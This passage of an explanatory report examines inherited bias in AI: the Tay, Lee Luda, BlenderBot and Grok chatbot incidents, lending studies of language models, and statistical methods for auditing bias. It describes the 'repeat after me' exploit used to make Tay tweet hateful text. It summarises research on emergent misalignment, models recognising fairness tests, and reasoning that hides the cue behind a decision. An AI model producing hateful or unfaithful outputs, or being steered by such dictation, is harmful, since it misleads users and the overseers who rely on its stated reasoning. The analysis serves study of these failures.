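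The clearest example is an anecdote from a developer, quoted by the researcher Russell Thomas on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The developer's chatbot became racist a day or two after it went live. Using the logs, the developer traced its hostility toward Asians to one especially vicious user. After some months of other conversations, the chatbot was much less racist but still occasionally made racist remarks.

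### Tay and "repeat after me"

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Tay was supposed to write like a 19-year-old American girl, and Microsoft told users that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. In 16 hours it sent more than 96,000 tweets, some of which praised Hitler, called for genocide or insulted women who had already been targets of online harassment. Microsoft took it offline and apologised.

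Thomas reconstructed the day from Twitter and 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users of the board's politics section opened a thread about Tay at 11:00 and spent almost six hours trying to provoke it, mostly without success. At about 16:50 someone discovered that Tay would repeat anything a user wrote after the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later another user posted instructions on the board.

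In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the blogger Davi Ottenheimer argues that Tay learned nothing from the trolls. They dictated a sentence, Tay copied it, and they published a screenshot that left out the request. Ottenheimer writes that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation caused almost all the objectionable ones. But he published only a small, non-random sample, so nobody can check the proportion.

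He also cites The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) as having reached the same conclusion, but this overstates what the article found. The Verge's reporter searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of text users had asked it to repeat, but added that some of the stranger ones came without such a request. Another news report from the time, preserved in the AI Incident Database, also attributes only some of the offensive tweets to these requests, probably including the call for genocide.

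There are several examples of offensive replies that nobody seems to have dictated:

- A user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".
- Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019).
- Tay praised the transgender athlete Caitlyn Jenner in one tweet and denied that she was a woman in another. The Verge found that users had not asked it to repeat either statement.
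- A reporter for MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) teased Tay about its abilities and got a tweet about rape in return.

Dictation probably explains many of the worst tweets, but not all of them. The unprompted ones could have come from live learning or from the original training data. Thomas first wrote that the dictated sentences had entered Tay's language system and that Tay reused them later, but he withdrew this the same day because he could find no case of it. He reads the tweet about Gervais as an ordinary mistake by a program that joins associated words without understanding them. The contradictory tweets about Jenner also fit this reading, since they do not suggest a settled opinion.

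MIT Technology Review blamed the training data, which it described as "a bunch of nasty tweets". Microsoft had said only that it used "relevant public data" that it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", along with material from professional comedians, and outsiders could not examine any of this material.

Microsoft also never explained what had gone wrong technically. Its head of research, Peter Lee, said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability and admitted to a "critical oversight", but The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) notes that he did not specify what Microsoft had overlooked. The company published no evidence of whether or how conversations changed Tay during those 16 hours.

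Thomas suspects that Tay's repeating came from a hand-written rule. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016), he traces it to ALICE, an open-source library for older, rule-based chatbots, and argues that Microsoft's testers should have removed it. Ottenheimer calls this proof, but Thomas had no access to Tay's code and described his claims as extrapolations.

As a safeguard, Tay gave prepared answers about certain topics, such as Eric Garner, a Black man who died after a police officer put him in a chokehold. During the day it also began sending almost identical replies about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in gaming. The Washington Post took this as a sign that staff had stepped in. But rules for specific topics are of little use if users can dictate any sentence they like.

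### Lee Luda and 9.4 billion private messages

The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users in under three weeks. Users then complained that it had insulted lesbians, transgender people and disabled people. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) reports that it also used a racial slur for Black people. Scatter Lab took it offline after 20 days, according to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021).

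Scatter Lab, the company behind Luda, had collected the training data through two other apps, one of which analysed people's chats to estimate how much their partners liked them. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated, and Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* (2021) summarises the commission's findings. Scatter Lab had trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Luda chose its answers from a database of 100 million messages from women in their twenties.

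Luda's offensive replies were therefore probably private messages that real people had sent. If only one message in 10,000 was hateful, the database would have held 10,000 hateful replies before anyone used the chatbot.

A harmless message can also become hateful when a chatbot reuses it in another conversation. Asked about transgender people, Luda replied, "Yuck, I really hate them". The woman who wrote that sentence might have been talking about a food, though nobody has published the original conversation. Such messages are hard to remove from a database because they contain no slur for a filter to catch. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, acknowledged that filtering out keywords could not prevent every inappropriate conversation, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021).

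Some users manipulated Luda, mainly into sexual conversations, and Koreans argued over who was to blame. Lee Jae-woong, a former head of the ride-sharing company Socar, held Scatter Lab responsible and told it to correct its biased training data. Namgung Hoon, the head of Kakao Games, replied that Luda was not to blame for reflecting young people's prejudices.

The regulator's reported findings concern personal data, so they do not settle that argument. In April 2021 it fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law. A clause about "new service development" in the apps' terms did not count as explicit consent to train a chatbot. The regulator found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data, although the company had claimed to have removed them. Scatter Lab had also published 1,431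 messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with details such as first names and locations.

Some of the users sued Scatter Lab. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that on 12 June 2025 a court in Seoul rejected the company's defence that the training was scientific research and that the data no longer identified anyone. The court awarded affected users between 100,000 and 400,000 won each ($73 to about $290). The company has appealed, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025).

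### BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that combined a language model with web search, to the American public in August 2022. Within days, users had published replies in which it repeated antisemitic claims about Jews and the economy or insisted that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Meta reported that users had flagged 0.11% of its replies as inappropriate. Learning from users' conversations is an unlikely cause of these early failures, because Meta was collecting feedback for later training. The chatbot's original training text and its web searches are more plausible causes.

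### Grok and the outdated instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when people mention it in a post on X (formerly Twitter). On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, repeated conspiracy theories about Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in a 1992 video game.

Four days later xAI published *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025), which traces the posts to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update caused outdated code to add a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. The company switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours after the update.

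xAI's engineers then tested which of the added lines had caused the trouble, and blamed three. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

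This is plausible, given how language models work. In the Northtown example, an instruction to match the tone of a forum post raises the probability of an insult from 10% towards 90%. The company stated that no other service using its models was affected, which suggests the instructions were the cause. But it published no results from its tests, so nobody outside the company can tell how much effect each line had.

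TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) reports that the historian Angus Johnston called xAI's explanation "easily falsified". In one of the most widely shared exchanges, Grok introduced antisemitism into a thread with no earlier bigotry and continued while several users objected. This is strong evidence against Musk's first explanation, that Grok merely copied its users' tone. It is weaker evidence against xAI's full account, since an instruction to be engaging and unafraid to offend could also affect Grok's replies in a polite thread.

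The dates also do not fit well with xAI's explanation. On 5 July, two days before the update, Grok posted that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). That weekend xAI had added a different instruction to Grok's prompt, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed this line on 8 July, but the company's later explanation does not mention it.

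In May, Grok had brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the company blamed a rogue employee. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts so that anyone could inspect them. But the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the published history. This fits xAI's story that the line came from old code. It also means that the published prompts had not shown everything Grok was told.

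Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. He said this before xAI gave its explanation, and he was judging the line about politically incorrect claims, not the three lines xAI later blamed. Other specialists, who had no direct knowledge of xAI's methods, told CNN that the cause was probably how the company had trained and rewarded its models.

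Even if xAI is right about the instructions, its claim that the problem was "independent of the underlying language model" is true only in a narrow sense. The instructions explain why the posts began when they did, but none of the added lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Where a thread did not supply the antisemitism, Grok must have got it from its training data or from something it retrieved. The training data therefore help explain why the posts took that form.

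A week later, users asked a new version, Grok 4, for its surname. It has none, so it searched the web and found the viral posts about "MechaHitler", according to the company's explanation quoted in Willison (2025). The company said Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought. The company changed the prompts to stop both. This was a small feedback loop, since the chatbot's old output became material for its new answers without any retraining.

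### When narrow training has wide effects

Since 2025, experiments relevant to Messing's suspicion have found that a limited change in training can alter a chatbot's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and gets code with a hidden security flaw. The examples contained nothing about race, politics or violence.

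The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were what they call misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans or dangerous advice. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named leading Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. On a broader set of questions the rate was about 6%, so the 20% partly reflects the choice of questions.

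A control experiment helps to explain the result. The researchers used the same kind of flawed code, but had the user request it for a computer security class, and the broad effect disappeared. The model therefore seems to have responded to what the examples implied about the writer, who in the original version was deceiving a user asking for help. A model's earlier training data includes many examples of how malicious people write, and the easiest way to fit the new data may be to write more like them in general.

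A version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases with some models. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored a model's normal behaviour.

This does not show that xAI had made such a change, but it does mean that a developer cannot predict how new training data will affect a model just by checking the data for offensive content. The flawed code would have passed any hate speech filter.

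### What chatbots share with scoring systems

A language model learns to predict what people did, just as the lending model learned to predict a loan officer's decisions. If those people wrote or acted out of prejudice, an accurate prediction repeats that prejudice. Grok's instructions resemble the cut-off in the postcode example because in both cases somebody outside the model made a choice that turned something the model had learned into harm.

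Users could make the chatbot Tay tweet a racist sentence by typing "repeat after me" and then the sentence, whatever its training data contained. Those tweets are therefore poor evidence of bias inherited from training data. Lending and tax systems have no real equivalent of this kind of dictation.

The greatest difference between chatbots and automated decisions is how soon people notice the bias. The Tay and Grok incidents each lasted only about 16 hours, and Luda's 20 days, because anyone who reads a hateful sentence can recognise it and share it. A refused loan or a request for more documents looks the same whether the reason is good or bad. Each person sees only one decision, so the pattern appears only when somebody compares thousands of them by group. The Dutch benefits model used citizenship for about five years, and the British visa tool ran for five.

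Publicity led companies to take these chatbots down quickly but did not reveal why they had failed. Outsiders still do not know what was in Tay's training data or how Grok behaved in xAI's tests. A language model can also be biased without attracting any publicity. A model that a lender used to judge loan applications could rate one group lower than another even if everything it wrote was polite.

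## Language models used to judge loan applications

A lender can paste an application into a general language model and ask whether to approve it. The model will answer even though nobody trained it to predict repayment from loan records. Its answer can draw on anything in its training text that links a name, a place or a way of speaking with money trouble. News reports about foreclosures, crime novels and forum posts could supply such links.

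A lender that distrusts its own records can check whom it refused and who defaulted. It usually can't inspect a language model's training text, because developers rarely publish it, even when they let anyone download the model. Developers also struggle to remove prejudice from the text. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, point out that it can be hard to tell whether a social media post expresses prejudice or describes someone's experience of it.

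### The paired test

Researchers look for bias by submitting the same application twice and changing only one cue, such as the applicant's stated race, name or dialect. The income, debts and loan are identical, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the cue. The test doesn't require knowing whether the applicant would have repaid, so it avoids the problem of selective labels.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications, with a typically white name on one application in each pair and a typically Black name on the other. The model made the same decision on both applications in 1,478 pairs. It approved only the white-named applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 10. Chance could easily produce a difference of two cases, so the test found no gap.

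A name can suggest social class as well as race, and a neighbourhood can also suggest property values, so the test measures the model's response to everything the cue suggests. It also misses any unfairness that affects both versions of the application equally, such as excessive weight on an input that acts as a proxy for race.

### The experiment with 1,000 mortgage applications

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known paired test in lending. The researchers drew 1,000 real applications from 2022 from the records that US mortgage lenders must report to the government. The public records contain no credit scores, so the researchers made six versions of each application, combining three invented scores (640, 715 and 790) with a label describing the applicant as Black or white. In April 2024 they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo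 whether to approve each version and what interest rate to offer.

The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

The researchers converted these gaps into credit-score points. Raising an applicant's credit score by 61 points increased the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so the racial gap of 8.5 percentage points was equivalent to about 120 credit-score points (8.5 / 4.3 × 61). The gap in interest rates was equivalent to only about 30. The approval figure is so high partly because credit scores had little effect on this model's approvals.

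Riskier applicants faced larger gaps. The estimates imply the following:

| Credit score | Gap in approval | Gap in interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 654 | 13.3 points | 0.47 points |
| 715 | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| 776 | 3.7 points | 0.24 points |

On an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower with a credit score of 654 would pay about $35,700 more interest over 30 years than an otherwise identical white borrower. High debts relative to income, or a large loan relative to the property's value, also widened the gaps.

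The researchers repeated the test on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approvals varied more. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a gap of 9.8 points, but one of Meta's models had none because it approved everyone. On average across the models, the racial gap was equivalent to about 52 credit-score points for approval and a little over 20 for interest rates.

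A lender would be unlikely to state an applicant's race, so the researchers also tested weaker cues on GPT-4 Turbo. When they used distinctively Black names instead of stating race, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10 points. Changing only the applicant's city, from the one with the state's smallest share of Black residents to the one with the largest, raised the interest rate by 0.06 points but did not clearly change approvals.

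To check whether the model was using race as a sign of real risk, the researchers matched 1,000 approved loans to later payment records. They found no significant difference in late payments between Black and white borrowers. Yet when they told GPT-4 Turbo the borrowers' race, it suggested interest rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers, after adjusting for credit score, debts and loan size. This is some evidence that the higher interest rates were unjustified, but the estimate of late payments is imprecise: the late-payment rate for Black borrowers could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points lower to 9 points higher than the rate for white borrowers. The sample also contains only approved loans, so it has the truncation fault described earlier.

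The researchers added a sentence to each question telling the model to "use no bias". The approval gap disappeared and the interest gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

### Newer tests with different results

Several tests from 2026 found no gap, or one that favoured minority applicants.

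In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put 40 names on each of 12 invented loan files and did the same for job applications and emergency patients. They planned 36 comparisons between groups. About two of these would look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, and none met it. In lending, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to matter much even if real.

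The loan files came from an earlier paper, *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which also found no consistent ranking of groups in lending. The two null results are therefore not fully independent.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 2,500 invented loan applications and found that some favoured women and minorities. Five approved women about 1.5 to 3 percentage points more often than men. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured ethnic minorities by up to 6 points and applicants from minority religions by 3.7.

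The researchers also compared the decisions with the models' written reasoning. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other despite the same ratio. In pairs where the religion sentence changed the decision, religion appeared in the reasoning only 12.4% of the time. A loan officer who reads the model's explanation would therefore usually miss the effect.

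Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report the largest gaps, in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They used 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. In a second version of each, they replaced the neighbourhood's figures for relative income and share of minority residents with those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. They tested four small models that anyone can download.

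Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused the minority-neighbourhood version of an application 12.0 percentage points more often on average, and 20.6 points more often for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The average gap was 8.8 points for a Llama model adapted for finance and 4.1 points for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B.

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused both versions of the applications almost equally often but gave different reasons. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it included the uninformative reason "Other" in 51.3% of refusals, compared with 7.7% for the white versions. The finance model sometimes cited credit history, which the applications did not contain, and did so more often for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia. An applicant who received that reason could waste months trying to repair a good record.

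Instructions to avoid bias were less reliable here than in Bowen and colleagues' experiment. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general instruction to be fair raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. The prompts did not use the chat format the models had been trained on, which may have weakened the instructions.

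### Why the results differ

The table shows the gap in approval rates. A minus sign means that the model approved the minority version less often.

| Test | Cue | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Stated race | GPT-4 Turbo | −8.5 points |
| Bowen and colleagues | Name | GPT-4 Turbo | −1.3 points |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Name | Gemma 3 12B | −0.1 points (not significant) |
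| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Five recent models | None detected |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | up to +6.0 points |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighbourhood | Llama 3.1 8B | −12.0 points |

The measured bias seems to depend heavily on the cue used to signal a person's demographic group. Tripathy and Buckmann also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found no gap by name, yet the same model had the largest gap by neighbourhood. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, chat history and stated race in questions about health, pay and law. The size and even the direction of the bias depended on the cue.

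The effect of a name or neighbourhood also depends on the rest of the application. Agarwal and colleagues' prompts had no credit score, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full file. Real lenders had also refused all of their applications, many of which may have been borderline. A small bias changes more decisions when more applicants are near the cut-off. Suppose a name lowers every applicant's score by 2 points and the cut-off is 60. If 100 applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about two lose their loan. If they are spread evenly from 55 to 65, about 20 do. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 loan files, so they may have had few borderline cases.

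Newer models may also have different biases from older ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent pairs of job applications to 14 models and found that racial bias had reversed between generations, with newer models favouring Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Developers train models to avoid discrimination, and this training may sometimes overcorrect. No comparable study has followed lending decisions across so many models.

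Some reported gaps are noise. Even without bias, the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups is normally about 2.25 times the difference between two repeated runs. Morla and colleagues admit that they mistook such a spread for substantial bias in an earlier draft. *MASCA* (2025), a test of a credit-assessment system built from several language models, reports that 14 of 115 outcomes changed when only the applicant's gender did, but 115 cases are too few to estimate a gap well.

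Models can also recognise a fairness test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four applications that were identical except for the names, the models judged all four equal every time, and usually identified the request as a fairness test when asked about its purpose. They almost never mentioned this unprompted when given single applications, so recognition is a weaker explanation for the lack of a gap between names in those cases.

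A model whose decisions show no racial gap may still contain information about applicants' race. Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the average difference between Gemma's internal numbers for Black-named and white-named applicants. When they strongly amplified this difference and added it to the internal numbers for white-named applicants the model had approved, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Differences between two sets of names from the same racial group had much less effect. A lender would not normally alter a model this way, but the result suggests that training had suppressed the association between race and refusal without removing it, so a later change to the model could bring it back.

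### Judging people by dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that a model can avoid open racism and still treat groups unequally. The researchers gave language models paired texts in African American English and Standard American English, without stating anyone's race, and asked about the writers. A pair might be "He been working there" and "He has worked there for a long time".

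The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect. Larger models showed no less bias against the dialect. Training on human feedback, which developers use to reduce openly racist answers, widened the gap between the models' direct statements about Black people and their treatment of the dialect. A lender that checks a model for bias by asking it about race could therefore get reassuring answers even if the model is biased against people who use the dialect.

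*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) has since found stronger dialect bias when a model compares two texts than when it rates each alone. Tonneau and colleagues' results imply that a model could pass a bias test that uses names and still fail one that uses dialect.

None of these dialect studies involved loans. Most of a loan application is numbers, but dialect could enter through a chat or a letter explaining a missed payment. In the closest evidence from lending, Arcuschin and colleagues found that two Gemma models approved formally written applications 3 to 4 points more often than informal ones. Both models and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured applicants with better English, which could act as a proxy for national origin.

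### What lenders use language models for

Lenders do not normally let a language model decide who gets a loan, as Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge. National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, an article on Bowen and colleagues' study, reports that lenders were not relying on AI for key decisions on new mortgages. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually predict default less well than conventional credit models when the data are in tables.

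Agarwal and colleagues cite a finding that 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, and that 63% of those used outside products for sorting documents, underwriting and risk scoring. That is about 24% of all mortgage lenders, but the figure combines three tasks and includes conventional machine learning, so it does not show how many lenders use a language model for any of them.

Language models are better suited to reading documents and answering customers, but bias can enter there too. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of models on mortgage paperwork, inserted deposits into bank statements and asked which ones might come from abroad. The models flagged deposits from companies with non-English names more often than those from companies with English names, by an average of 64.9 percentage points. If a lender asked for extra proof of each flagged deposit, some immigrants would face more paperwork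 and delay, even if a conventional model made the credit decision.

All these gaps come from experiments, and none of the studies examined a lender's live system. The results suggest what could go wrong, but they are not evidence that a language model has caused a lender to refuse anyone unfairly.

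## How to test a system for inherited bias

A paired test can show that a name or a dialect changes a decision, but not how a system treats the people who actually apply. For that, a tester needs the system's real decisions and, as far as possible, their outcomes. The work has six steps:

1. Fix the decision and the groups to compare.
2. Obtain or estimate each person's group.
3. Compare how often the system selects members of each group.
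4. Compare error rates and calibration.
5. Get outcomes for cases the system did not pick.
6. Rerun the system with another target, other inputs or other training records to locate the cause.

Testers often have to start step 5 before finishing step 4, because a lender can't count the reliable applicants it refused without some evidence about them.

### Fixing the decision and the groups

A lender makes several decisions about each applicant, including whether to approve the loan and what interest to charge. A gap between groups can appear in one decision but not another, so each needs its own test.

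The tester also has to choose whom to count. A comparison among applicants cannot show whether a lender's advertising kept a group from applying. Using the local population for comparison can reveal this, but it also picks up differences unrelated to the lender, such as how many people in each group want a mortgage.

It is best to write down a short list of groups and measures before looking at any results, because when a test makes many comparisons, some will show a gap by chance. But a short list can leave out combinations of groups. For example, a test that compares women with men, and old people with young people, can miss a gap that affects only older women.

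### Estimating race from names and addresses

Many organisations do not record race, and US lenders generally may not ask for it outside mortgages. Tax returns do not record it either, so Elzayn and colleagues used Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) to estimate it. The method starts with a group's share of the population and adjusts it for how common a person's first name, surname and neighbourhood are in that group.

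Here are invented figures for one taxpayer:

| | Black people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 12% | 88% |
| Have this first name | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Have this surname | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Live in this neighbourhood | 8 in a million | 2 in a million |

Multiplying down each column gives 12 × 3 × 2 × 8 = 576 for Black people and 88 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 176 for everyone else. (The thousands and millions cancel out.) The estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black is 576 / (576 + 176), or 77%.

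The multiplication assumes that, within each group, names are unrelated to each other and to where people live. Elzayn and colleagues call this a strong assumption that is probably false. If people with these two names tend to live in such neighbourhoods, the address partly repeats information already in the names. In the extreme case, the address adds nothing and the right answer is 72 / (72 + 88), or 45%.

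The researchers checked their estimates against the self-reported race of about 2.5 million North Carolina voters. The two generally agreed, although the method seemed to underestimate how many claimants of the low-income tax credit were Black. Only 4.4% of all taxpayers had an estimated probability of being Black of 90% or more, while the average probability was 12.2%. If the estimates are right on average, about two thirds of Black taxpayers fell below 90%.

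A tester who counts everyone above 50% as Black will therefore put many people in the wrong group. These mistakes are systematic, since Black people with common names in mixed neighbourhoods are the most likely to be miscounted. The estimates can help measure a gap between groups but cannot establish one person's race.

### Putting bounds on the gap

A small example shows how Elzayn and colleagues calculated low and high estimates of the gap. Each row of this table covers 1,000 taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The tester sees only the first and last columns.

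| Probability of being Black | True audit rate, Black | True audit rate, others | Audit rate in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 2% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 2% | 1% | 1.2% |

The true rates are 2.8% for Black taxpayers (28 audits of 1,000 people) and 1.2% for others, a gap of 1.6 points.

The first method divides each audit according to the probability that the taxpayer is Black. An audit in the top row counts as 0.8 of an audit of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of an audit of someone else. This gives audit rates of 2.48% for Black taxpayers and 1.52% for everyone else, a gap of 0.96 points. This gap is too small because the method spreads audits evenly within a row, when Black taxpayers in fact received more than their share.

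The second method draws a straight line through the two audit rates and extends it to probabilities of 0% and 100%. The line runs from 0.67% to 3.33%, a gap of 2.67 points. This estimate is too high because the method counts all of the extra audits in the top row as an effect of race. People in that row face more audits whatever their race, perhaps because they are poorer.

The true gap lies between the two results if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and audits people with higher probabilities more often than others of the same race. The researchers found both patterns in the North Carolina data. If only one holds, both methods err in the same direction and the true gap lies outside the range. The probabilities must also be accurate on average. The researchers note that without such assumptions, the data could not have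 shown even which group the IRS audited more.

### Comparing selection rates

After identifying the groups, the tester can calculate each group's approval, audit or search rate and the disparate-impact ratio, which is one group's rate divided by another's. US employment guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This rule of thumb does not account for sample size. If a lender approves eight of ten applicants from one group and six of ten from another, the ratio is 0.75, but two more approvals in the second group would make the rates equal.

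Even a lender with truncated data can carry out this step, but it does not show whether a difference is justified.

Testers often also compare people with similar incomes, debts and credit scores. This shows whether the system treats similar records alike, but it can hide bias, because adjusting for an input removes from the comparison any unfairness that enters through that input. In the postcode example near the start, a tester who compared only people in the same postcode would have found no gap, although the system approved 90% of one group and 10% of the other.

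### Comparing success rates among the people selected

Another common check compares outcomes between groups, using only the cases the system picked. If searches of one group find offences less often, officers may be searching that group on weaker grounds. In lending, if one group's borrowers default unusually rarely, the lender may have held them to a higher standard.

The comparison misleads when risk is spread differently within the groups. Take 1,000 travellers from each of two groups:

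| Risk of an offence | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 people | none |
| 30% | none | 200 people |
| 12% | 100 people | none |
| 5% | 800 people | 800 people |

Officers search everyone with a risk of at least 20%. They search 100 people in A and find 60 offences, a success rate of 60%. In B they search 200 people and also find 60, a rate of 30%. The officers look biased against B, although they applied the same standard to everyone.

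Now the officers become prejudiced against A and start searching its members once their risk reaches 10%. They search 200 people in A and find 72 offences, a success rate of 36%, which is still higher than B's. So the check still suggests bias against B, even though the officers are discriminating against A.

A tester has to compare the risk of the last person the officers chose to search in each group, which is now 12% in A and 30% in B. This requires finding cases close to the cut-off, as Blattner and Nelson did with the extra borrowers whom banks accepted before an inspection. Average success rates can justify a closer look, but they do not establish bias in either direction.

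### Why the fairness measures conflict

A tester who has outcomes can compare calibration and error rates. These can point to opposite conclusions about the same system.

A lender gives every applicant a risk of either 10% or 60% and refuses those with 60%. Both figures are correct in both groups, so the score is calibrated. But 20% of group A would default, compared with 30% of group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
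|---|---|---|
| Refused (60% risk) | 200: 120 would default, 80 would repay | 400: 240 would default, 160 would repay |
| Approved (10% risk) | 800: 80 default, 720 repay | 600: 60 default, 540 repay |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800, or 10% | 160 of 700, or 23% |
| Share of defaulters missed | 80 of 200, or 40% | 60 of 300, or 20% |

Reliable applicants from B are more than twice as likely to be refused. The lender can correctly point out that a 60% risk means the same for everyone, and a refused applicant can correctly point out the difference in false positives.

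The lender could reduce B's false positive rate to 10% by refusing only 175 of its 400 high-risk applicants, chosen at random. It would then approve 225 people from B with a 60% risk and refuse everyone from A with the same risk. It would also approve 65% of B's defaulters, compared with 40% of A's, so the gap between the groups' false negative rates would widen.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the reason in 2017. The false positive rate must equal

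p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

where p is the group's true default rate, v is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and m is the share of defaulters the system misses. For A this is 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 10%. If v and m are the same in two groups but p is not, the false positive rates have to differ. The exception is perfect prediction. Then v is 1, nobody is wrongly refused, and both false positive rates are zero.

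When groups have different default or fraud rates, an imperfect system can be calibrated and have equal false positive rates only if its false negative rates differ between groups or it applies different cut-offs to them. Better inputs can shrink all these gaps, but someone still has to choose which error matters most. A tax office that freezes refunds during an audit, for example, has a good reason to watch its false positives. The choice also depends on each group's recorded default or fraud rate, which may itself come from skewed records.

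### Getting outcomes for the cases the system passed over

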